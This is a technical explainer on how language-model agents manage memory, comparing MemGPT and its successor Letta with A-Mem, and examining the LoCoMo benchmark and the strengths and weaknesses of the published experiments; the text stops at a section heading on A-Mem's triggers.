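# Agent-managed memory in language-model agents: MemGPT, A-Mem and MemInsight compared

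## Context windows, stored memories and who controls them

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop: the model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and continues until it has finished. Agent memory is text that the program stores outside the model and retrieves when a later step needs it. Since 2023, researchers have tried having the model itself help manage that store. MemGPT (2023) gives the model tools for moving text in and out of what it can currently read. A-Mem (2025) has a model write notes, link them, and rewrite old ones as new ones arrive. MemInsight (2025) has a model label past exchanges so that a later search can find them. All three address the same practical problem, that a model can use earlier steps or exchanges only when the program includes them in its input.

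### What a model can read at once

Language models process text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in the Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can refer to while it produces a response, and the response takes up part of it. In an agent, the instructions, tool descriptions and everything the tools return count toward the limit along with the conversation, according to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models.

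A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and an ordinary call doesn't change them. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn. The total number of tokens processed therefore grows much faster than the conversation. If each turn adds k tokens, the model processes nk tokens at turn n and kn(n + 1)/2 over all n turns. After 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 5.05 million.

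Early models had context windows of about 8,000 tokens, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's developer guide *Long context*. At the end of 2026 the leading laboratories offer roughly a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for each of its two latest models, and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list 1,048,576 for the cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon. A million tokens is about eight novels of average length, or all the text messages a person has sent in five years. On those figures, many people's entire history with an assistant would fit. With windows this large, Google suggests supplying all the relevant material up front, though it grants that summarising and searching remain useful in particular cases.

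Cost is one reason to keep prompts short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists input at $10 per million tokens and doubles the rate for the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore costs $18 for input alone, while a prompt of 5,000 tokens containing a few well-chosen memories costs five cents. Caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of an opening that many prompts share, cuts the price of the repeated part to a tenth. If nearly all of the long prompt is cached, it costs about $1.80, still 36 times as much as the short one. The model also generally takes longer to start responding to a longer prompt.

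Accuracy is the other reason. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as "context rot". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a related finding, that models recall material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end. Google's guide reports accuracy of up to about 99% when a model has to find a single fact in a long input, and lower, widely varying accuracy when it has to find several. The companies don't quantify the decline, but they sell models with long context windows and have little reason to exaggerate it. Measuring it for a given model and task requires a full-context baseline, a comparison in which the model receives the entire history and no memory system.

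Some histories will be too long for any context window. Anthropic's API rejects a request whose input exceeds the limit, and the company recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary. Each round of summarising loses more detail. In Du's hypothetical example, an instruction from the first day of a project, never to call the production database directly, survives one round but is gone by the third. Du therefore recommends also keeping the raw records outside the window.

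### Finding stored text by meaning

Text stored outside the window is external memory, and the model can use it only after something has brought it back in. Most systems search for it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and a separate, smaller model produces it. That model has learned to give texts of similar meaning lists that point in similar directions. The program computes an embedding for each memory when it saves it and another for the query when it searches, and then ranks the memories by how closely their directions match the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

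cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the query "Where does Maya's sister live?" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), and that the store holds these four memories:

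| Stored memory | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's sister lives in Madrid. | (6, 8, 0) | 50 / (5 × 10) | 1.00 |
| Maya's sister moved to Lisbon in May. | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Maya's dog is afraid of thunder. | (0, 3, 4) | 12 / (5 × 5) | 0.48 |
| The invoice is due on Friday. | (0, 0, 5) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

A search for the best two returns both sentences about the sister and leaves out the dog and the invoice. It ranks the outdated sentence first, so a search limited to one result would have given the model the wrong city. Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, not which statement is newer or whether one has replaced the other. Designers can add dates, keyword matching or filters to the search. They can also store the memories in a database or graph that records how they relate, but then they must decide in advance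 which relations to record.

How much text is stored as one memory also affects retrieval. Single sentences give precise matches but can split a chain of events into pieces that mean little alone. Storing whole sessions keeps the chain intact, but retrieving them also brings back a lot of irrelevant text.

### The life of a memory

Embedding search predates agents. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program looks up passages in a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, and puts them in the prompt. Agent memory uses the same machinery on a store that the agent's own activity keeps changing. Du writes the difference into two formulas:

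aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent has a goal g and receives an input x. The function R retrieves content from the memory store M, and the model π uses the input, the goal and the retrieved content to choose an action a. The function U then updates the store, using its old state, the input, the action, the result o and any signal r of success. With a fixed set of documents, the second formula reduces to Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ, because answering a question doesn't change the manuals. An agent's store changes with use, and its entries affect later actions, which in turn affect what is stored next. A false entry can therefore do damage for a long time, whereas a mistake in answering from a manual normally affects only that answer.

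Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the work into formation, evolution and retrieval. For comparing particular systems it helps to cut a little finer, into five stages:

- **Writing.** The system turns part of an exchange into a stored entry. It may copy the words as they stand or have a model extract the facts that look useful.
- **Organising.** It adds whatever will help to find the entry later, such as an embedding, a date, keywords, labels or links to other entries.
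- **Retrieving.** It forms a query, searches, and places the results in the context window.
- **Revising.** It changes existing entries in the light of new ones. When Maya's sister moves, the line about Madrid needs correcting or at least an end date. Revision also includes consolidation, which means merging, summarising or rewriting stored memories. In an example of Du's, three separate records of a user correcting the date format become one general record that the user puts the day before the month.
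- **Forgetting.** It deletes entries or ranks them lower, because they are out of date, because nobody has needed them, or because the user has asked for their removal.

Few systems put equal effort into all five. According to Du, consolidation gets too little attention and usually depends on developer-written rules or periodic summaries, both fragile and hard to check.

Much later work followed the pattern of two systems from 2023. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, simulated a town of 25 characters and saved each character's observations with a time, an importance score and an embedding. The model periodically drew broader reflections from these observations. MemoryBank, by Zhong and colleagues, stored a chatbot's past conversations, summaries of them and a description of the user, and let unused entries fade.

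### Fixed triggers and agent triggers

Each of these stages needs a trigger. The question of who decides what to store, retrieve and discard has two basic answers. Du calls it perhaps the most consequential question in agent memory design, and the least discussed.

In fixed-trigger memory, the program controls when memories are written and searched. In a customer-support assistant, for example, the program might prompt a model after every tenth message to list the facts worth keeping. Before every reply, it would embed the customer's latest message and paste the five nearest memories into the prompt. The model writes the entries but doesn't control when, and it can't search for other memories if those five are useless.

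In agent-triggered memory, the agent chooses when to write or search, and does so by calling a tool. In MemGPT, for instance, the model can call `archival_memory_search` partway through a task with a query in its own words, read the results, and search again if they are not enough. It can also choose not to search.

The distinction is about timing, which is separate from how much a model contributes. A-Mem and MemInsight rely heavily on a model to compose, link or label memories, but the surrounding program determines when that work happens. A system can also combine both kinds of trigger, for example by saving every exchange automatically and letting the agent decide when to search.

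Du considers fixed rules predictable and easy to debug, but says they don't account for context. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the useful memory is the error log from two sessions ago, but the question is a poor query for finding it. An agent that writes its own query can name the program and the error, though a program with fixed rules can get the same advantage by having a model rewrite every query. An agent that decides when to use memory may also fail to save something that later matters, or may answer without searching its memory. Du notes that the results depend on how well the model follows instructions and how clearly the developer has described the memory tools to it. Developers can also train a model to use such tools, which changes how well it decides, but the agent still makes the decision.

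### LoCoMo and its scores

Most comparisons between memory systems rest on one dataset, LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They gave each language-model agent a persona and a timeline of events in that persona's life, then had pairs of agents talk over many sessions, sometimes sharing images. Human annotators checked and edited the conversations for consistency with the timelines. Models wrote the first drafts, though later papers sometimes describe the result as dialogue between humans. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. The dataset has tasks in answering questions, summarising events and producing dialogue with images, but memory research mostly uses the questions.

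Published descriptions of LoCoMo's size conflict. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes 50 conversations averaging about 305 turns and 9,200 tokens, whereas *AMA* (2026) describes 10 conversations averaging about 590 turns (27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns) and 16,600 tokens. The A-Mem paper gives 7,512 questions, and the MemInsight paper gives 30 dialogues. Most of the conflict appears to come from the existence of two versions. The early version has fifty shorter conversations, and the 7,512 questions probably belong to it. The other has ten longer conversations, whose averages agree with those that Maharana and colleagues published. The figure of 30 dialogues fits neither version. Recent comparisons use the ten conversations, and "LoCoMo" here means that set. It has five types of question, with 1,986 questions in total according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). The sample questions in the table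 are invented.

| Type | What it requires | Sample question | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | One fact from one past session | Which city did Maya's sister move to? | 841 |
| Multi-hop | Facts from several sessions, combined | Which of Maya's relatives have moved abroad? | 282 |
| Temporal | The order or date of events | Did the sister move before Maya changed jobs? | 321 |
| Open-domain | A remembered fact plus general knowledge | In which country does Maya's sister live now? | 96 |
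| Adversarial | Noticing a false premise | When did Maya's brother move to Lisbon? | 446 |

Many papers leave out the adversarial questions and report results on the remaining 1,540. *RecMem* (2026) does this, following earlier work. As a result, a system that always gives an answer isn't penalized for doing so when the conversation doesn't contain one. An overall score on four question types also can't be compared with a score on five. Among the four types, single-hop questions make up 55% of the total, so they dominate any plain average. A single open-domain question changes the score for its type by a percentage point.

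LoCoMo's ten conversations of 16,600 tokens are short by 2026 standards. A million-token window could hold any one of them sixty times over, and GPT-6 Astra can read a whole one for about 17 cents. A full-context baseline is therefore always possible on LoCoMo, and a memory system has to be more accurate or cheaper than that baseline to be worth using.

Researchers score the answers in several ways. One is F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. F1 is easy to compute and repeatable, but crude. The wrong answer "8 May 2023" scores 67 against the reference "7 May 2023", while the correct answer "She lives in Lisbon" scores only 40 against the reference "Lisbon", because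 its extra words reduce P to 1/4 even though R is 1. Systems that give short answers therefore have an advantage, whether or not they remember more.

An LLM judge is a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, the judge scores each answer 0 or 1. An LLM judge can accept a correct answer worded differently from the reference, but its marks depend on the model and instructions used, and they can vary from run to run. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) accounts for this variation by running its judge three times and reporting the mean and spread, along with F1.

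Recall@k is the share of the needed passages that appear among the first k retrieved. If a question depends on two passages and only one is among the first five results, recall@5 is 50%. The measure scores only the search, so a system can do well on it and still answer badly if the model has the right passage in its context window but draws the wrong answer from it.

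## Virtual context: how MemGPT moves text in and out of the window

MemGPT manages a model's context window much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. A computer has a small, fast main memory and a larger, slower disk. Virtual memory lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. The operating system divides the program's data into blocks called pages, keeps the pages in current use in main memory and leaves the rest on disk. When the program refers to a page that isn't in main memory, the hardware triggers a page fault, which pauses the program while the operating system copies the page in from disk, moving another out if it needs the room. The program then resumes as if the page had been there all along. Mason (2026), in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, dates the technique to the Atlas computer of 1961. Before that, programmers had to write the swapping into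 their own programs.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) treats the context window as a computer's main memory and a database as its disk. Moving text between the two creates a virtual context, which makes the window seem larger than it is. GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens at its release, enough by the paper's estimate for 1,000 tokens of instructions and about 140 messages of 50 tokens each. MemGPT was meant to let an agent built on such a model keep up a conversation for months or answer questions about documents of a million tokens. The model moves much of the text itself by calling tools, which the paper calls functions.

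### The parts of the system

The prompt that the model reads has three parts, and the program keeps two databases outside it.

| Part | Where it is | What it holds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Window | An explanation of the memory system and the functions | Read-only |
| Working context | Window | Key facts about the user and the agent's persona | The model edits it by calling functions |
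| Message queue | Window | A running summary, then recent messages, warnings, function calls and results | The program adds new entries and removes the oldest |
| Recall storage | Database | Every message sent or received | The program saves messages automatically |
| Archival storage | Database | Notes and documents of any length | The model writes to it, or a developer loads documents |

A fact such as the home city of Maya's sister belongs in working context, where the model sees it on every call without having to search for it. Working context has a fixed size. If the model tries to add text when it is full, it gets an error and has to shorten or replace something. The queue is first-in-first-out, so the oldest messages leave first when space runs out. They remain in recall storage, but the model has to search for them before it can use them again.

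MemGPT combines fixed triggers with agent triggers, although Packer and colleagues call its memory editing and retrieval "entirely self-directed". The program saves every message, decides when old messages leave the queue, and has the summary rewritten when they do. The model controls what goes into working context and archival storage, and when to search. It can't choose which messages leave the queue because, as Mason points out, it can save information but can't explicitly release it.

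### One cycle, from event to reply

The program calls the model when an event occurs. An event may be a message from the user, a warning about space, a notice that a document has finished uploading, or a timer, which allows the agent to run when nobody has written to it. Suppose that Maya writes that her sister has moved from Madrid to Lisbon, and asks for the name of the café her sister recommended last year. A MemGPT agent might handle the message like this:

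1. The program converts the event to plain text, adds it to the queue and saves it to recall storage.
2. It joins the instructions, working context and queue into one prompt and calls the model.
3. The model responds with a function call that changes "Madrid" to "Lisbon" in working context. The call includes a flag, `request_heartbeat=true`, which asks for another turn.
4. The program checks the call's arguments, runs the function and adds the result to the queue. If the function fails, it adds the error message, and the model can correct the call.
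5. Because of the flag, the program immediately calls the model again. This time the model searches recall storage for the café, again with the flag.
6. The program adds the first page of search results to the queue and calls the model a third time. The model can ask for another page or use what it has. It finds the name and sends Maya a reply, which is also a function call, `send_message`. It leaves out the flag, so the program waits for the next event.

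Maya's single message has taken three model calls, each with the whole prompt as input. Returning search results in pages keeps a long list from overflowing the window. According to Letta, which took over MemGPT's development, the flag was off by default, so an agent stopped unless it set the flag. A model that searched without setting it would stop before reading the results.

### What happens when the window fills

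The program counts the tokens in the prompt and acts at two thresholds. Packer and colleagues give 70% and 100% of the window as examples, and half the window as the amount to remove. For a window of 8,192 tokens:

warning: 0.70 × 8,192 ≈ 5,734 tokens

flush: 1.00 × 8,192 = 8,192 tokens

eviction: 0.50 × 8,192 = 4,096 tokens

At the first threshold, the program puts a "memory pressure" warning in the queue. The model can then copy important facts to working context or archival storage. At the second, the program removes about 4,096 tokens of the oldest messages. It has a model write a new summary from those messages and the previous summary, and puts the new one at the head of the queue. (The response needs space in the window too, so a working system has to flush a little earlier than 100%.)

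With 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 50 tokens per message, the warning comes after about 95 messages and the flush after about 144, so the model has about 49 messages in which to save what it needs. The flush removes about 82 messages and leaves 62. If the new summary takes 200 tokens, the prompt is then 4,296 tokens long, and the next flush comes about 78 messages later.

MemGPT therefore summarises a detail from the first message at about message 144, then again at about messages 222 and 300. In Du's example, repeated summarising like this lost the instruction about the production database. MemGPT keeps the original wording in recall storage, so the model can recover the detail, but only if something prompts it to look.

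### The original experiments

Packer and colleagues tested the design on conversations and documents, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Far stronger models have since replaced all three, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The MemGPT paper's main conversation test, deep memory retrieval, used a dataset in which people played consistent personas over five chat sessions of about a dozen messages each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a question that only someone who had taken part could answer, such as where the two speakers had gone for lunch after surfing. An LLM judge graded the answers. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was worse at calling functions, rose from 38.7% to 66.9%.

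However, GPT-4 "on its own" had only a summary of the five sessions, which Packer and colleagues acknowledge was lossy, while MemGPT could search the full record. The model could have read the full record instead, because it was short enough to fit in the window. Five sessions of 12 messages at 50 tokens come to about 3,000 tokens, which is 37% of GPT-4's window and 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) later ran that comparison in *Zep*, using the same test of 500 conversations. They work for Zep, which sells a competing memory system. In the table, the scores for the running summary and MemGPT are from Packer and colleagues, and the others are from Rasmussen and colleagues.

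| What the model worked from | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| A running summary of all sessions | 35.3% | – |
| MemGPT, searching the full record | 93.4% | – |
| A summary of each session | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| Facts retrieved by Zep | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| The whole conversation | 94.4% | 98.0% |

A model that read the whole conversation scored one percentage point higher than MemGPT, a difference of five questions. That gap is too small to mean much, because the teams used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo. MemGPT's 58-point lead over the running summary is harder to defend, because summarizing each session separately closed most of the gap. Rasmussen and colleagues also wanted to test MemGPT with GPT-4o mini, but found too little detail in the original paper to reproduce its method.

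The instructions also favoured MemGPT. Packer and colleagues told the baseline to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked the information, but told MemGPT to give its best guess. They told the judge to be generous and to accept a reply that touched on the same topic as the reference answer. A lucky or vague guess could therefore earn credit for MemGPT where the baseline had to abstain. The questions were also flawed. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, each asks for a single fact, and some mention a "weird hobby" or a "favorite drink to relax with" that nobody in the conversation had described in those terms. The results support only the modest conclusion that MemGPT could find by searching nearly everything that a model could find by reading the whole conversation. Conversations of 60 messages were too short to test the more important question of whether MemGPT could do the same with a history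 too long for a model to read in full.

A second conversation test asked the agent to open a new session with an engaging message. Packer and colleagues scored each opener by its similarity to facts in the speakers' personas. On one version of the measure, MemGPT scored between 0.830 and 0.868, depending on the model, while human-written openers scored 0.800. The researchers note that MemGPT's openers were wordier and covered more of the persona, which raises the similarity score whether or not a reader would find them engaging. They also found that storing facts in working context was key to good openers, which makes sense because a greeting gives the model little to search for.

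#### Nested key lookup

For this test, Packer and colleagues generated 140 key-value pairs of random identifiers. The model received a key and had to return its value. In the nested version, the value could itself be a key to another value, and the model had to follow the chain to its end. The researchers tested up to four levels of nesting, with 30 different orderings of the pairs. The full list took up about 8,000 tokens, roughly the whole of GPT-4's window.

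Without MemGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell to zero at one level of nesting, usually because it returned the first value it found. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached zero by three levels. GPT-4 with MemGPT was unaffected by the number of levels. It searched for each value in turn and stopped when a search returned only the pair containing that value, which meant the value wasn't also a key. With MemGPT, the other two models did better than they did alone, but they began to fail at two levels because they stopped searching too soon.

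The baseline models had every pair in their context windows, so a lack of space doesn't explain their failure. They had to trace the chain in a single response, while MemGPT could take one step per call. Much of the gain probably came from breaking the problem into steps, which a program can do without external memory.

#### Questions about documents

The document test was closer to the situation Packer and colleagues had designed MemGPT for. They took 50 questions from a standard set and loaded Wikipedia passages and their embeddings into archival storage. The baseline models received the best-matching passages in their prompts. MemGPT used the same embedding search but could page through the results and try new queries. A correct answer had to include the passage that supported it.

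The passage containing the answer often ranked below the first dozen results, so a baseline that received only a few passages missed it. GPT-4's accuracy rose as it received more. MemGPT could have reached any passage by requesting more pages, but it often stopped early, even though its prompt included an instruction to keep searching and a statement that the answer was in storage. Its accuracy therefore depended on how long it kept searching rather than on how many passages fit in the window. The test also had only 50 questions. At an accuracy of 60%, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points in either direction.

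### Where the paging analogy breaks down

On a computer, the hardware checks each memory reference, and a program can't continue without a page it needs. A language model will still produce an answer when relevant text is missing, and nothing in MemGPT detects the gap. The model has to infer from the text in its window that something useful lies outside it, and then call a search function. Du calls the failure to do so "memory blindness" and notes that it leaves no error message or log entry, only a slightly worse answer. Hu and colleagues describe the same silent failure in agents that don't search because they overestimate what they already know.

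Mason nevertheless argues that the analogy is structural, not just a metaphor, and built a system called Pichay to show it. Pichay sits between a coding assistant and the model. It replaces old file contents in the prompt with a short note giving the file's name and size and advice to read it again if needed. Mason counts a page fault when the model requests the removed file. The notes seem to help. When a fresh copy of the model resumed one session, it wrote, without being told to, that it would reread files because some had been "paged out". MemGPT's running summary is much vaguer about what has left the window.

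However, a count of requests misses files that the model needed but never asked for. Mason replayed recorded sessions and reports 354 faults in 1.39 million simulated removals, or 0.025%. That figure is probably too low even for requests, since a model that still had the text in its window when the session was recorded had little reason to ask for it again. Faults were more common in live use. In an ordinary coding session, the model reread one of the four files that Pichay had removed. In a session of 681 turns, Pichay removed files 606 times and recorded 659 faults, and the session ended when it hit the provider's limit on requests.

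Thrashing occurs when a program needs more pages at once than main memory can hold, and the computer spends its time swapping them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a computer with 256 terabytes of virtual addresses and 16 gigabytes of physical memory, which runs well only while the data in active use fits in physical memory. Likewise, virtual context doesn't help much with a task that requires the model to consider more text at once than its window can hold.

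#### Searching without an address

A program has the exact address of the page it needs, but a model has to describe what it wants in words, and the description may not match the stored text. *MemMA* (2026) includes a LoCoMo question about when a character named Melanie went to a museum. An agent rewrote its query in five rounds, with variations like "Melanie museum trip date", and kept retrieving memories of parks, beaches and camping. A version with a separate planning step worked out that the missing item was a date, recognised it in the text already retrieved, and stopped rewriting.

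A search can also return a relevant memory that misleads the agent. In an example from *Knowing the Store* (2026), a user plans a Saturday hike and later cancels it. An agent that retrieves the plan but not the cancellation has no obvious reason to search again.

The hardest cases are questions that give no hint that a memory is relevant. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, though not MemGPT, on 125 such cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions it. The systems recalled stored facts up to 100% of the time when asked about them directly, but none took the relevant fact into account more than 14.4% of the time when the question was indirect. The model had the knowledge it needed, since it succeeded in 84.0% of cases when the fact was already in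 its window. Letting an agent search for up to fifteen steps didn't solve the problem.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the question resembled the stored fact too closely, so search should do much better on everyday questions. But many of the cases they kept involved health and safety, where missing a fact can cause harm. Keeping a simple user profile in the window throughout raised the score to 68.8%. MemGPT's working context can serve the same purpose if the model records the allergy there and doesn't later overwrite it. The model can't be relied on to do this, since some of the systems that failed already kept a profile alongside their search.

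#### The cost of keeping text

Keeping a page in a computer's main memory takes no extra processing, so operating systems try to minimise page faults. A model, by contrast, processes its whole prompt on every call. In Mason's example, a 5,000-token file that stays in the prompt for 20 turns adds 100,000 tokens of processing, while removing it and reading it once more adds 5,000. On this reasoning, a program should remove any text that the model won't need on the next turn.

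Caching weakens the argument for removing the file. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, keeping the file costs the same as 10,000 uncached tokens, only twice the cost of rereading it. Rereading also takes another model call, with the rest of the prompt as input. When text is removed from the middle of a prompt, the provider can no longer reuse its cached processing of the text that follows. Frequent removal can cost more than it saves, particularly if the model soon retrieves the text again.

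Pichay provides a function that lets a model indicate which files it has finished with. This is an advantage over an operating system, which has to guess from past use which pages a program will need.

### From MemGPT to Letta

Letta kept MemGPT's editable working context and generalised it into memory blocks. In May 2025, Letta described a memory block as a section of the prompt with a label, a text value, a size limit and an optional description of its use. The original MemGPT had two blocks, one for facts about the user and one for the agent's persona. If the agent told a user that it liked vanilla ice cream, for example, it could record this in the persona block and give the same answer next time. Developers using Letta can add other blocks, make a block read-only, or share one between several agents. The program saves the blocks in a database and inserts their current values into the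 prompt each time it calls the model. Shared blocks also let one agent talk to the user while another maintains the first agent's memory.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, several of whom also worked on MemGPT, tested a related idea. A model usually starts thinking about a document or a conversation only when a question arrives, and the user waits while it does. They had the model work on the material beforehand. Given a context c but no question, it draws inferences that may be useful later and writes a new version, c′. When the question q arrives, the model answers it from c′ with a smaller budget of tokens, b:

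S(c) → c′

T_b(q, c′) → a

Here S is the work done between conversations, T the work done while the user waits, and a the answer. To test this, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a description and a final question, and showed the model only the description at first. Once it saw the question, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy as it did without preparation. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder one. Preparation also uses tokens, but several questions about the same material can share it. With ten questions per description, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in the background.

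The benefit depended on how easy the question was to predict from the context. When the model could use many tokens at question time, ordinary reasoning did slightly better, possibly because the prepared text contained distracting material. Results were similar in a software test where the model explored the code in advance, then had to identify which files a new feature would change. Preparation cut the tokens needed at question time by a factor of about 1.5 when the token budget was small, but ordinary reasoning could do better when the budget was large. The experiments covered mathematics and code, so they don't establish that background work improves an assistant's memory of its user.

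Asking a model to infer facts for later use is also risky. Lin and colleagues prompt the background agent to draw all the conclusions it can and, where it is uncertain, to replace the old facts with the most likely conclusions. The agent that later talks to the user may have no way to tell which entries the user stated and which the background agent guessed.

Letta's newer agent design drops much of MemGPT's original design, including the `request_heartbeat` flag and the `send_message` function, because developers now train models to call several tools in a row and stop when they have finished. Letta reports that the change significantly improved performance with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but gives no figures. However, the agent no longer has a built-in concept of timed turns, so a developer who wants it to run on a schedule has to explain this in the prompt.

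According to Letta's *MemFS* documentation, every Letta agent now keeps its memory as text files in a repository managed by Git, a program that records each change and can restore earlier versions. Letta loads the files in the top folder into the prompt on every turn, much as MemGPT did with working context, and the agent opens the others when it needs them. The agent can also move files in and out of the top folder, according to Letta's announcement of the design. Background agents periodically review recent conversations, save what seems important, and merge or split files that have become disorganised. The agent that talks to the user can still edit its memory, but much of the upkeep now happens on a schedule.

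An index of the stored files stays in the prompt, so the agent has some idea of what exists outside the window. This partly makes up for the missing page fault if the file names are informative. By default, the agent finds files by reading the index and using ordinary file search, and embedding search is optional.

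## Linked notes that are revised as new ones arrive: A-Mem

MemGPT stores messages in their original words, and the model has to write a query that will find them. A-Mem does more of the work when it saves a message. A model writes a description of the new message, links it to older ones, and may rewrite the descriptions of those older messages.

A-Mem borrows from the Zettelkasten, or "slip box", a note-taking method in which each note holds a single idea. The writer links each new note to related ones, and these links organise the notes in place of a filing system chosen in advance. In *A-Mem*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) have a language model write and link the notes. They were responding to memory systems built on graph databases, which require a developer to define the possible relations beforehand. In their example, an agent that learns a new way to solve a mathematics problem can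 file it only under relations that already exist.

### What a note contains

A note m has seven parts:

m = {c, t, K, G, X, e, L}

Suppose Maya tells her assistant that she has signed up for a Portuguese class. The note might look like this:

| Part | Example | Source | Can later notes change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, content | "I've signed up for an evening class in Portuguese." | The program copies the message | No |
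| t, time | 3 June 2026, 19:40 | The program | No |
| K, keywords | Portuguese, evening class, language | A language model | In the paper, but not in the released code |
| G, tags | education, languages, leisure | A language model | Yes |
| X, description | Maya is starting to learn Portuguese. | A language model | Yes |
| e, embedding | A list of 384 numbers | An embedding model | Only if the program recomputes it |
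| L, links | The note on her sister's move to Lisbon | A language model | Not in the released code |

Two formulas describe how the program builds the note:

K, G, X ← LLM(c, t, P₁)

e = f(c, K, G, X)

First, the language model reads the message, its time and a prompt, P₁, and returns the keywords, tags and description. Then the embedding model f converts the message and all the generated text into a single embedding. The embedded text doesn't include the time, so a search for "last June" can't match a note by date unless the message or its description mentions the date.

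In one example from the paper, the LoCoMo question is "Which hobby did Dave pick up in October 2023?" Dave's message says that he has taken up photography, but never uses the word "hobby". The model added "hobby" to the note's keywords and tags, which probably brought the note closer to the question. The model was also prompted to cover the intended audience, so it ended the description by saying that Dave wants to engage a friend in conversation. That doesn't help to distinguish the note from others, because it is true of almost every message in LoCoMo.

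### How a new message changes the store

Suppose the store already holds three notes when Maya mentions her class. In one she says that her sister has moved to Lisbon, in another that she is saving up for a trip in the spring, and in the third that her dog hid under the bed during a storm. The program then takes these steps:

1. It has the model write keywords, tags and a description for the new message, and computes the embedding.
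2. It compares the new note n with every stored note j by cosine similarity, cos(eₙ, eⱼ).
3. It selects the k notes with the highest similarity as the neighbours, N. With k = 2, these might be the notes about Lisbon and the trip.
4. It has the model choose links from among the neighbours: Lₙ ← LLM(mₙ, N, P₂). The model links the class to the sister's move.
5. It has the model decide whether to revise each neighbour: mⱼ* ← LLM(mₙ, N without mⱼ, mⱼ, P₃). The model changes the description of the trip from "Maya is saving for a trip" to "Maya is saving for a spring trip, probably to see her sister in Lisbon", and adds the tag "Portugal".
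6. It replaces the old version of the neighbour, mⱼ, with the revised version, mⱼ*.

Limiting the model to the k nearest notes keeps the computation needed for each write from growing with the store. But the model can't link two notes whose embeddings are far apart, even if the events they describe are closely connected.

When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding and retrieves the k most similar notes. Xu and colleagues' diagram also shows the program retrieving notes linked to these, but their retrieval formulas omit this step. If asked about Maya's plans for Portugal, the program could now find the note about the trip, even though that note never mentions the country.

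The new description may also be wrong, since Maya could be saving for a trip to Norway. Her original sentence stays in the note, so a model that reads the whole note can detect that she never named a destination. But nothing marks the destination as a guess, and later revisions may build on it.

#### The released code

The formulas imply one model call to write the note, one to link it and one to revise each neighbour, or twelve calls when k = 10. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the released code makes two calls. The first writes the note, and the second handles the links and revisions.

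*A-mem*, a code review from a project called Commonplace, describes several other ways the released library differs from the idea. The model can change a neighbour's description and tags, but the library doesn't immediately update the neighbour's entry in the search index. In Maya's case, a search for Portugal could still miss the trip until the library rebuilds the index. The library has a field for a note's revision history but never fills it in, so the previous description is lost. It also keeps notes only in the running program's memory, so a developer who wants them to survive a restart has to add a way to save them.

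The paper's prompt lists merging and pruning among the possible actions, but the library does neither automatically. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also lists no step in A-Mem for combining notes or filtering out obsolete ones. The store therefore grows with every message, and an outdated statement stays alongside the newer one.

#### Fixed triggers in an "agentic" system

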